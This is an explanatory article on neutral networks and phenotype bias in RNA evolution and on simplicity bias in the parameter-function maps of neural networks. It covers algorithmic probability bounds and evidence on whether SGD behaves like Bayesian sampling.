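# Neutral networks in evolution and simplicity bias in neural networks

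## What are neutral networks, and why do a few phenotypes dominate?

In evolutionary biology, a neutral network is a set of genotypes that produce the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. The genotype is the inherited sequence, and the phenotype is the structure or trait it produces. Genotypes usually far outnumber phenotypes, and a few phenotypes account for most genotypes, while most phenotypes have very few. This unevenness is called phenotype bias. Because mutation acts on genotypes, a phenotype with many genotypes arises far more often than one with few.

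Ard Louis, a physicist at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues argue that the map from a neural network's parameters to the function it computes has a similar bias, and that this helps to explain why neural networks learn as well as they do. Neural networks are computing systems, unlike neutral networks, which are sets of sequences.

### RNA as a worked case

A genotype–phenotype map assigns a phenotype to each genotype. Biologists can define one at any scale. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) mentions both the map from RNA sequences to their folds and the map from genes to body plans. RNA is convenient to study because a computer can work out the fold from the sequence.

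An RNA molecule is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself, so that A can bond with U, G with C and, a little less stably, G with U. The sequence is the genotype, and the pattern of bonded letters, called the secondary structure, serves as the phenotype. In the sequence GGGGAAAACCCC, for example, the four Gs bond with the four Cs, and the As form a loop at the turn. This is usually written ((((....)))), with matching brackets for bonded letters and dots for free ones. Mutating one of the As in the loop usually leaves the fold unchanged, but changing the first G to an A breaks the outermost bond and so changes the phenotype.

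All the sequences that fold into one structure make up its neutral set. Single mutations may not connect the whole set, because turning a G–C bond into a C–G bond requires two changes, and either change alone breaks the bond. A stem of *n* stacked bonds therefore splits the neutral set into around 2ⁿ separate pieces, as Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015) explain in *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness and can both reduce and enhance evolvability*. Each piece is a neutral network, though usage of the term varies. Fontana and Schuster (1998), in *Shaping Space*, also allowed steps of two mutations, which can join such pieces.

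### Many sequences, few common structures

Much of this picture comes from Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana, Peter Stadler and Ivo Hofacker. Their short paper, *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* (1994), drew together results that had appeared since the 1980s, as Ferrada recounts in *The Architecture of Genotype–Phenotype Maps*. They relied on two algorithms. The folding algorithm finds a sequence's most stable structure, the one with the lowest free energy, using measured energies for each kind of stack and loop. The inverse-folding algorithm searches for sequences that fold into a given structure. Folding random sequences gives the frequency of each structure, and inverse folding shows where the members of a neutral set lie.

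Schuster and colleagues found that there are far more sequences than structures and that the frequencies of structures follow a generalized form of Zipf's law. As with words in a text, frequency falls roughly as a power of rank, so a few structures are common and many are rare. Sequences that share a structure are scattered at random across the space of all sequences. Common structures nevertheless have connected neutral networks that run through that space, so a sequence can change step by step into a very distant one while keeping the same structure.

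Every common structure can also be found close to any starting sequence. Hofacker (1994), in *The Rules of the Evolutionary Game for RNA*, put the distance at less than 20% of the maximum. For sequences of 100 letters, Schuster and Fontana (1999), in *Chance and necessity in evolution*, give an average of 15 mutations. Such a small number is plausible because more than 10²⁴ sequences differ from a given 100-letter sequence in exactly 15 places, while the upper bound that Schuster and Fontana use allows fewer than 10²⁴ structures of that length.

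For short chains nobody has to sample, because a computer can fold every sequence there is. Greenbury and colleagues give these totals:

| Length | Sequences | Folded structures | Sequences that do not fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.8 million | 57 | 85% |
| 15 | 1.07 billion | 431 | 65% |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 11,218 | 33% |

At length 20, 95% of sequences map to 10% of the phenotypes, according to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* (Greenbury and Ahnert, 2015). That figure must count the unfolded chain as a phenotype, since a third of all sequences do not fold. *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (Dingle, Schaper and Louis, 2015) reports that 5% of the folded structures, about 560, account for 58% of all sequences, so the bias does not depend on counting the unfolded chain. Neutral sets at this length differ in size by more than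 ten orders of magnitude.

The exact counts depend on the folding software. In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) found 47 structures at length 12, compared with 57 in earlier work. They also tried a much cruder predictor that leaves out the energies of particular letters and ranks structures by a fixed order of preference. It produced only 36 structures, but the 27 most common had nearly the same frequencies as before. The results differ among structures that fewer than 0.07% of sequences form.

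### Free positions multiply

The bias arises because some phenotypes constrain fewer positions in the sequence than others. A mutation at a constrained position usually changes the phenotype, while the other positions are free to vary. Each free position in RNA multiplies the size of the neutral set by four, because any of the four letters can go there. A phenotype with ten more free positions therefore has a neutral set about a million times larger.

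Greenbury and Ahnert isolated this effect in a toy map whose genotypes are strings of 16 zeros and ones. Everything up to and including the first "11" determines the phenotype, and the rest has no effect. All strings that start with "11" therefore share one phenotype. Their other 14 positions are free, so this phenotype has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 genotypes, a quarter of the total. At the other extreme, 610 phenotypes use all 16 positions and have a single genotype each. The toy map also reproduces several other features of the RNA map, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on anything specific to RNA chemistry. A phenotype that constrains few positions takes little information to specify, which is one reason common phenotypes tend to be simple.

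In real RNA, letters in loops are mostly free, while letters in stems are constrained but not fixed. A bonded pair can hold only six of the 16 possible combinations of two letters. A structure with *k* bonds in a chain of length *L* can therefore have at most $6^k \times 4^{L-2k}$ sequences. The actual number is smaller because many of those sequences fold into a different, more stable structure.

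### Drift, robustness and the arrival of the frequent

A population on a neutral network can accumulate mutations without changing its phenotype. Selection does not oppose this drift, and as the sequences change, so does the set of new phenotypes one mutation away. Schuster and Fontana compare this to a game in which the player moves on one board and collects the pay-off on another. Moves that leave the pay-off unchanged still change which moves are possible next, so a player who seems stuck can keep moving until an improvement is within reach.

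This works only if enough mutations preserve the phenotype. The share of single mutations that do so is called robustness. In a sample of sequences with the cloverleaf fold of transfer RNA, Schuster and Fontana found that 28% of single mutations preserved the fold. If phenotypes were assigned to sequences at random, a phenotype's robustness would equal its frequency, which averages about 10⁻¹³ for chains of 55 letters. Dingle and colleagues calculate that a neighbouring sequence is actually around 10¹² times more likely than that to share the fold. A large connected network needs roughly one neutral neighbour among the 3*L* that each sequence has, and most structures meet this threshold. Common phenotypes also tend to be more robust.

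Phenotype bias has a further consequence, which Schaper and Louis (2014) describe in *The arrival of the frequent*. Suppose that *N* individuals, each with a sequence of *L* letters, all have phenotype *q*, and that each letter mutates with probability μ per generation. Write $\phi_{pq}$ for the chance that a mutation of a *q* sequence yields phenotype *p*. The population then produces about $NL\mu\phi_{pq}$ individuals with phenotype *p* in each generation, and the median wait for the first of them is

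$$T_p \approx \frac{\ln 2}{NL\mu\,\phi_{pq}}.$$

$\phi_{pq}$ is approximately proportional to *p*'s share of all genotypes, so a phenotype with a thousandth as many genotypes as another takes about a thousand times as long to appear. In simulations of 20-letter RNA, Schaper and Louis saw the most frequent phenotypes after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, 42% of the phenotypes that were a single mutation away from the starting network had still not appeared. The approximation is rough because similar sequences have similar neighbours, which slows discovery, and because almost a quarter of all phenotypes, including some with large neutral sets, could not be reached from the starting network by a single mutation.

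Schaper and Louis then simulated competition between a common phenotype and a fitter, rarer one. A population of 1,000 individuals with 12-letter sequences began on a neutral network of 1,932 genotypes. A mutation there led to the common phenotype with probability 0.067 and to the rare one with probability 0.0015, about 45 times less often. The common phenotype was 0.2% fitter than the starting one. They varied the rare phenotype's advantage from 0.2% upwards, tried a range of mutation rates, and ran each simulation until one of the two phenotypes had become fixed (spread to the whole population). The common phenotype was much more likely to become fixed, even when the rare one was much fitter, because it appeared earlier and repeatedly and so had many chances to spread before the rare one first appeared.

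The design favours this result because no single mutation led from the common phenotype to the rare one, and because each run stopped at the first fixation. The simulation therefore shows which phenotype fixes first, but not where a population would end up given unlimited time. However, a 45-fold difference is tiny by the standards of longer RNA, where discovery times span ten orders of magnitude and a rare phenotype may never appear.

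### Natural RNA looks like random RNA

Many natural RNA molecules do a job themselves instead of carrying the instructions for a protein. Dingle and colleagues took such non-coding RNAs, 20 to 126 letters long, from a public database and compared their structures with two baselines, the folds of random sequences and a random sample of all possible structures. If selection could pick freely among structures, there would be little reason to expect natural RNA to resemble the folds of random sequences.

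Natural RNA has neutral set sizes, stem numbers and robustness close to those of RNA folded from random sequences, and far from those of structures picked at random. At length 55 there are about 4 trillion possible structures. About 75% of all sequences fold into just 4 billion of them, or 0.1%, and about 75% of the natural structures are among those 4 billion. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA that cuts itself and has evolved repeatedly, has three stems. That is close to the most likely number for a random sequence of its length, whereas the average over all possible structures is about ten. Dingle and colleagues infer that the ribozyme keeps reappearing chiefly because it is easy to find.

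Dingle and colleagues report that the match persists in a curated subset of RNAs whose secondary structure is known to be important. They use this to answer the objection that the match arises only because structure doesn't matter to the molecule, so that selection leaves it to chance. They think many of the common structures are good enough for the job, and that selection then refines the letters. Natural RNAs do show a trace of selection, as they have slightly more bonds than random ones and so are probably more stable. One exception to the match is viroids, small circular RNAs that infect plants, which have far more bonded letters than chance would give and significantly smaller neutral sets than random sequences, according to the review *From genotypes to organisms* (2020).

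These results rest on computed folds for both the natural and the random molecules. Dingle and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 73% of bonds for a method like theirs. Such methods typically cannot predict pseudoknots, folds in which bonds cross. As a check, the team examined 214 structures that other researchers had determined by experiment, and the number of stems in most of these also agreed with the random-sequence baseline. A more serious limitation is that secondary structure only partly determines what an RNA molecule does. Function often requires particular letters in particular places, so the set of working sequences is smaller than the fold's neutral set. Real molecules also keep unfolding and refolding, as Goldbach and colleagues note. More generally, one genotype in a living thing can give several phenotypes, depending on the environment and on chance, as Nichol, Robertson-Tessi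 and colleagues (2019) stress in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*.

### Neural networks and the puzzle of generalization

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and it may have billions of them. Each setting of the parameters gives one function, for instance from pictures to labels. Many settings give the same function, so the map from parameters to functions is also many-to-one. Training usually starts from random parameters and proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small sample of the data and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that should lower the error on that sample. Large networks are more than flexible enough to memorize their data. A network that learns to label photographs correctly can also be trained to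 fit random labels, where there is no pattern to learn. So for ordinary data, too, some parameter settings get every training example right and nearly every new example wrong. SGD uses only the training error, which does not distinguish those settings from the useful ones, yet the networks it produces usually generalize, meaning that they do well on new examples.

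## Why would random parameters give simple functions?

Useful parameter settings may far outnumber useless ones. If most settings of a network's parameters give simple functions, and the pattern in the data is also simple, then a setting that fits the training examples will often fit new ones too. Whether random parameters give simple functions depends only on the map from parameters to functions, so researchers can study it without training a network.

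### A network small enough to count

Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, gives an example that can be solved exactly. The network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. Two units, *g*₁ and *g*₂, read both inputs, and a third unit, *f*, reads the results, so the output is *f*(*g*₁(*a*,*b*), *g*₂(*a*,*b*)). Each unit computes some logic function of two inputs. Such a function is a truth table with four entries, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. Choosing one for each unit gives 16³ = 4,096 settings, but the network as a whole can still compute only 16 functions. An even split would give each function 256 settings. The actual split is this:

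| Function computed by the network | 1s in its truth table | Settings per function |
|---|---|---|
| Always false, always true | 0 or 4 | 680 |
| Eight functions, including AND and OR | 1 or 3 | 216 |
| Six functions, including "copy *a*" and XOR | 2 | 168 |

The unevenness comes from *f*. Because *g*₁ and *g*₂ are random, each row of the network's truth table is a randomly chosen entry from *f*'s four. If *f* has two 1s, each row is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 16 functions are equally likely. If *f* has a single 1, each row has a 3/4 chance of being 0. If *f* is constant, so is the network. Averaged over all choices of *f*, each constant or lopsided function is more likely than any function with two 0s and two 1s.

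So the number of settings that produce a function depends only on how many 1s are in its outputs. XOR, which is true when *a* and *b* differ, has 168 settings, the same as "copy *a*", although copying one input is simpler by most standards. The bias in this example therefore depends on the balance of 0s and 1s, not on complexity in general.

More layers make the bias stronger. The share of "always false" rises from 17% to 25% with one extra layer and to 31% with two. It approaches one half as the network gets deeper, with "always true" taking the other half, because once every unit in a layer is constant, all later layers are constant too. A very deep random network of this kind is therefore simple but useless, since it almost always computes a constant. Fink shows that the other functions develop their own bias before the two constants dominate, with their probability falling exponentially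 with the information needed to specify them, as measured by the number of 1s. For *k* inputs, the constants start to dominate at around 2*ᵏ* layers.

### Short programs and probable outputs

Kolmogorov complexity is a more general measure of simplicity, defined as the length of the shortest program that prints an object. A very short program can print the 1,000-digit string made by repeating "01" 500 times, but a record of 1,000 coin flips usually has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string, because a program can include a translator from one language to another. No general method can compute the exact value, so researchers estimate it by compressing the object.

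*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) uses monkeys at typewriters to explain why random programs tend to have simple outputs. On a keyboard with *M* keys, a monkey types the 1,000 digits of "01" repeated 500 times with probability 1/*M*¹⁰⁰⁰. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey can produce the same digits by typing a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, which has probability 1/*M*²¹.

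The coding theorem makes this exact. Take a computer that can run any program, write the programs in bits so that no program is the beginning of another, and feed the computer random bits. The probability *P*(*x*) that it prints *x* then satisfies

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)},$$

where *K*(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* and *O*(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on *x*. The lower bound is immediate, since random bits spell out the shortest program with probability $2^{-K(x)}$. The upper bound, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, means that all the longer programs for *x* together add no more than a constant factor. Each extra bit of complexity thus roughly halves the probability.

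RNA folding and neural networks are not computers that can run any program, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for maps that assign an output to every input:

1. Given the map and the size of its input space, a short program can go through every input and list all the outputs with their probabilities. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program, not its running time.
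2. From this list, the program can assign a binary code to each output, with shorter codes for more probable outputs. A standard method uses about −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits. An output that a quarter of the inputs produce gets a code of about two bits, and an output that one input in a million produces gets about 20.
3. The program and the code together identify *x*. Given the map, *x* therefore has a description of about −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits, and its shortest description cannot be longer than that.
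4. If the map itself takes few bits to describe, including it in the program adds little. So *K*(*x*) is at most about −log₂ *P*(*x*), which means that *P*(*x*) is at most about $2^{-K(x)}$.

In practice a compression-based estimate $\tilde K(x)$ has to replace *K*(*x*), and two constants absorb the resulting errors:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}.$$

Both *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *x*. The slope *a* is approximately log₂ of the number of outputs, divided by the largest output complexity, and *b* is zero by default, so a rough prediction requires very little knowledge of the map.

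Dingle and colleagues list five conditions for the bound:

- The map is simple, meaning that it takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical output does.
- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- The number of outputs is itself large.
- The map is nonlinear, because a linear map has no bias towards any output.
- The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs. The digits of π, for instance, have a short program, but a compression algorithm treats them as complex.

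The bound is only an upper one, so although a probable output must be simple, a simple output can be rare. Even a map that gives every output the same probability satisfies the bound. The derivation therefore shows which outputs a bias can favour, but doesn't prove that any particular map is biased. Many outputs lie far below the bound, though a randomly chosen input usually leads to an output near it. The bound also doesn't imply that most random inputs give simple outputs. Each complex output is improbable, but there are exponentially more complex outputs than simple ones, so they can have a higher total probability.

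### RNA, random matrices and protein complexes

The prediction works well for RNA chains of 55 letters. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences and rewrote each structure as a string of bits. They measured its complexity with a version of Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string. There are too many possible structures to find probabilities by counting repeats, so the team used an algorithm that estimates the size of each neutral set. They calculated the slope, *a* = 0.32, from the number of structures and the maximum complexity, and used the sample only to set *b* = 3.2. The resulting line closely follows the upper edge of the estimated probabilities. The pattern is much less clear for chains of around ten letters, as expected, because the derivation is exact only for very complex outputs. The team found similar results in models of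 the body clock and financial trading, and in a set of rules for drawing plants.

They also built a map that is strongly biased, but not towards simplicity. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of randomly chosen 1s and −1s, then replaces each negative result with 0 and every other result with 1. More than half of the inputs map to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability is unrelated to its complexity. The map doesn't meet the first condition, because its matrix contains 1,024 random entries while an output has only 32 bits. Those random entries determine which outputs are common. When the team instead built each matrix by shifting a single row along one place at a time, simplicity bias appeared only if the row had a simple pattern.

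This matrix map looks like one layer of a neural network, but its weights are fixed and the data varies. The question about neural networks is what happens when the weights vary.

The bound offers an explanation for symmetry in biology. Many proteins work in complexes of several units. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 such complexes from a public database and measured the complexity of each by the smallest number of different binding surfaces needed to assemble it. Symmetric complexes need fewer because they reuse the same surfaces. The most frequent six-unit complexes are simple and highly symmetric, far more so than the set of all possible six-unit complexes.

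Johnston and colleagues also tested whether symmetry can become common when selection doesn't favour it. They simulated evolution in a model where square tiles stick together to form flat shapes, and all shapes made of 16 tiles are equally fit. There are about 13 million such shapes, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that became fixed in the simulated populations. The simulation shows that biased variation alone can produce a strong bias towards symmetry. It doesn't exclude a role for selection in real proteins, and Johnston and colleagues think the close numerical match between the tiles and the protein data is probably partly due to chance. Evidence is scarcer for whole organisms. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that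 he designed as a simplified model of development, but notes that real developmental systems are much harder to test.

### From genotypes to parameters

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the same reasoning to neural networks. They called the map from parameters to functions the parameter-function map. The terms correspond as follows:

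| Evolution | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Genotype | One setting of all the parameters |
| Phenotype | Function |
| Genotype–phenotype map | Parameter-function map |
| Neutral set | All parameter settings that give one function |
| A phenotype's share of all genotypes | A function's probability under random parameters |

The probabilities in the last row make up the prior over functions. Parameters vary continuously, so the size of a neutral set becomes a volume instead of a count.

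A neural network's parameter-function map seems to meet the conditions for the bound. It is nonlinear, there are a huge number of possible functions, and many parameter settings produce the same function. The map is also simple, because a short program can load the parameters into the network and evaluate it on every possible input. The length of that program grows only slowly with the number of inputs *n*, whereas a typical function from *n* bits to one bit takes 2*ⁿ* bits to specify. For seven inputs, however, that is only 128 bits, which is not much compared with the length of the program. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect simplicity bias in a small network, but an experiment is needed to show whether the bias exists.

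Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 units and one output, which has about 2,000 parameters. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A function of seven bits is a truth table with 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions, and the team checked that the network could express almost all of them. They then sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion samples would almost certainly not include the same function twice.

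In fact some functions came up again and again. When the team ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law,

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})},$$

where *r* is a function's rank. The formula has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, and if it holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws cannot reveal probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰. Drawing the parameters from other distributions barely changed the curve.

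The team also compared each function's probability with the Lempel–Ziv complexity of its truth table. Every high-probability function had low complexity, as the bound predicts. Other complexity measures gave similar results, including the length of the shortest logical formula the team could find for each function.

Nobody can list all the functions of larger networks, so the team looked at how a network labels a fixed set of 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. They drew 250 random parameter settings for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images. They calculated the probability of each resulting set of labels with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. They measured complexity as the share of images for which a small change could flip the label. Simpler labellings were much more probable. This test is less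 direct than the first one because it relies on an approximation and on only 250 samples.

### Proofs for special cases

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the 2018 bound assumes bias. They prove that bias exists in the simplest neural network, a perceptron without a threshold. This network multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, every possible number of 1s in the truth table, from 0 to 2*ⁿ* − 1, has the same probability, 2⁻*ⁿ*.

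The proof first fixes the sizes of the weights and then varies their signs. With two inputs and a larger first weight, the four possible choices of sign work out like this:

| Sign of larger weight | Sign of smaller weight | Inputs that give 1 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| + | − | 10, 11 | 2 |
| − | + | 01 | 1 |
| − | − | none | 0 |

Each choice of signs gives a different number of 1s, and all the choices are equally likely. The same holds for any number of inputs. With seven inputs, the function that is always 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128 by itself. The seven functions with a single 1 share another 1/128, and the far more numerous functions with 64 1s also share 1/128.

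As in Fink's example, this is a bias towards lopsided truth tables. But Mingard and colleagues also found differences among functions with the same number of ones. In their samples of perceptrons with seven inputs, the seven most probable functions with 64 ones were those that copy a single input. This suggests some preference for simplicity beyond the balance of zeros and ones, although the proof does not cover it. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks without thresholds, adding ReLU layers never weakens the bias towards lopsided functions and usually strengthens it.

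De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that very wide random networks that sort strings of *n* bits into two classes are simple in a different sense. The fewest bit flips that change a string's class number at least √(*n*/(2π ln *n*)) on average, or about 13 when *n* is 10,000. If the bits are flipped in random order, the number needed is proportional to *n*, and was about *n*/3 in simulations. For a function chosen at random from all possible functions, the corresponding numbers are one and two.

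Functions that are insensitive in this way have low Kolmogorov complexity, but some functions with low Kolmogorov complexity are highly sensitive. The parity function, which extends XOR to many inputs, gives 1 when the number of 1s in the string is odd. It has a very short program, yet flipping any bit changes its value. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing it is exponentially small in *n*. Random networks are therefore biased towards only some of the functions that a programmer would call simple.

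### The choice of activation function

Whether the bias exists, and how strong it is, depends on the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared random networks with different activation functions. An activation function is the rule that each unit applies to its total input, such as ReLU, a sine wave, a bell curve or the S-shaped function tanh. Each network had two inputs, so the team could plot its output as a greyscale picture. They measured how quickly the brightness varied across the picture and how well the output could be compressed.

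Almost all random ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, bell-curve or sine units, greater depth and larger weights made the pictures far more complex. Weight size matters less for ReLU because scaling a unit's input by a positive number just scales its output by the same number, whereas with the other units it changes the shape of the output. Mingard and colleagues likewise note that some tanh networks have an almost uniform prior over functions.

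Teney and colleagues also found that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, push towards simplicity. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, pushes towards complexity. The width of the network has no effect. The team also designed a network with no preference between slow and fast variation. With random parameters it produces something like white noise, and it is practically useless for learning. Most of these experiments used very small networks, but the team also generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The sequences were fairly repetitive, more so with ReLU units and less so with tanh or sine units.

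A bias towards simplicity helps only when the target is simple. Teney and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a modular arithmetic task, which differed in how rapidly the correct answer alternates as the sum of the inputs grows. ReLU networks learned the slowest version. On the faster versions, they could reach perfect accuracy on the training examples but failed on new examples, while some networks with other activation functions succeeded after the team tuned them towards higher complexity. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit came with a band of colour, and either the digit or the colour was enough to predict the training labels. Networks with the strongest bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, and those with a moderate bias were best at reading the digit.

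## Does training follow the bias of random parameters?

Training starts from random parameters, but SGD then changes them and could reach functions that random parameters almost never produce. The bias of random networks therefore explains generalization only if training preserves it. One training method certainly preserves it, but that method is far too slow for practical use.

### Guess and check

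Guess and check draws parameters at random and tests the network on the training examples. Unless every answer is right, it discards the parameters and draws again. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it ends with a particular function *f*. If *S* is the training set and *P*(*f*) is the prior over functions, then

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

Here *P*(*S*|*f*) is 1 if *f* gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. Functions that make a mistake drop out, and for the others the formula reduces to

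$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

*P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, which is also the chance that a single draw succeeds. The posterior probability of each fitting function, *P*(*f*|*S*), is its prior probability scaled up by the same factor, so one that was ten times as likely as another before the data is still ten times as likely afterwards.

Fink's network with 4,096 settings can serve as an example. Suppose the training data show that the output is 1 for the inputs 00 and 11. Four functions fit, and they differ on the inputs 01 and 10:

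| Function | Output for 01 | Output for 10 | Settings | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1 | 1 | 680 | 17% | 53% |
| False only for 10 | 1 | 0 | 216 | 5% | 17% |
| False only for 01 | 0 | 1 | 216 | 5% | 17% |
| True when *a* = *b* | 0 | 0 | 168 | 4% | 13% |

The four functions have 1,280 settings in total, so *P*(*S*) is 31% and guess and check needs about three draws on average. It returns "always true" 53% of the time, compared with 25% for a learner with no preference among the four.

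Whether this helps depends on the true function. Guess and check gets each unseen input right 70% of the time if that function is "always true", but only 30% of the time if it is "true when *a* = *b*". Averaged over all four possibilities, it is right 50% of the time, the same as tossing a coin. The "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory generalize this result by showing that every learning method does equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible targets.

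### A bound on the error

*P*(*S*) also indicates how well guess and check will generalize. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 random training examples right, so inaccurate functions rarely fit a large training set. If the functions that do fit have a high total prior probability, most of that probability must belong to accurate ones.

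Valle Pérez and colleagues made this precise with a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that gives guarantees for learners with a prior. Let ε be the average error on new examples of the functions that guess and check returns. If some function can fit the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *m* training examples,

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

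The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so the bound can be useful even when a network has far more parameters than training examples. Whether it is useful depends on the prior. If all ways of sorting *m* images into two classes were equally likely, *P*(*S*) would be 2⁻*ᵐ* and the bound would be slightly above 50%, which is useless.

The team calculated the bound for training sets of 10,000 images, with each dataset's ten categories merged into two classes. They estimated *P*(*S*) with the approximation for infinitely wide networks, then trained real networks for comparison. A convolutional network gave these results:

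| Dataset | Actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The bounds are loose, and the one for CIFAR10 is barely better than guessing, but they rank the three tasks correctly. They also rise with the actual error when some of the training labels are replaced by random ones. The MNIST bound implies a *P*(*S*) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰. This is too small for guess and check to work in practice, but far larger than the roughly 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ it would be without any bias.

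The theorem applies to guess and check, but the actual errors come from networks trained with variants of SGD. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples almost uniformly from the parameters that fit the data. Their evidence came from training the seven-input network many times and counting how often each function came up. They used two variants of SGD because plain SGD failed to fit the data. The frequencies were close to the Bayesian probabilities, with some scatter, and they wrote that the question needed much more work.

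### Comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to a range of standard networks and datasets. For each one, they estimated how likely SGD was to end at a given function once it fit all the training data, and how likely random parameters were to give that function, provided that they fit the data (the Bayesian probability). The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction of possible functions with high Bayesian probability. They concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and is not the main source of the networks' preference for functions that generalize.

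Nobody can run guess and check on such networks, so the Bayesian side of the comparison again came from the wide-network approximation. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that infinite-width results do not directly apply to the finite networks that people use. Some evidence suggests that the approximation is accurate for random networks. When Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million random parameter settings for a network with 784 units per layer, the frequency of each labelling of ten MNIST images agreed very well with the approximation. But that check covers only the prior, and the more serious doubt is about training.

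During training, a network's inner layers can learn to detect patterns useful for the task, such as edges or shapes in images. The infinite-width approximation leaves out this process, called feature learning. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Louis, Mingard (2025) answers the question in the 2021 paper's title with the section heading "Depends on the neural network". He concludes that SGD and similar methods approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but no longer do so when networks learn features.

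### Weakening the bias

If the bias in the prior causes good generalization, weakening it should make generalization worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using tanh networks with seven inputs and ten layers. They weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the random starting weights, which pushes these networks into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

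The team trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. Networks with a small weight spread generalized well on simple targets. Those with a spread eight times as large did much worse on the same targets and usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

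The weaker bias was still enormous by ordinary standards. The team estimate that in the chaotic networks the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. It failed because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2*ᴷ*. If each function's probability falls as 2⁻*ᴷ*, the two effects cancel:

$$P(K)\;\approx\;\underbrace{2^{K}}_{\text{number of functions}}\times\underbrace{2^{-K}}_{\text{probability of each}}\;\approx\;\text{constant}.$$

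There are about 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity, and the training data can determine which level is right. If the probability falls only as 2^(−*αK*), with *α* below 1, the total probability at complexity *K* grows as 2^((1−*α*)*K*), so a random network will probably be complex, even though each simple function is more likely than each complex one.

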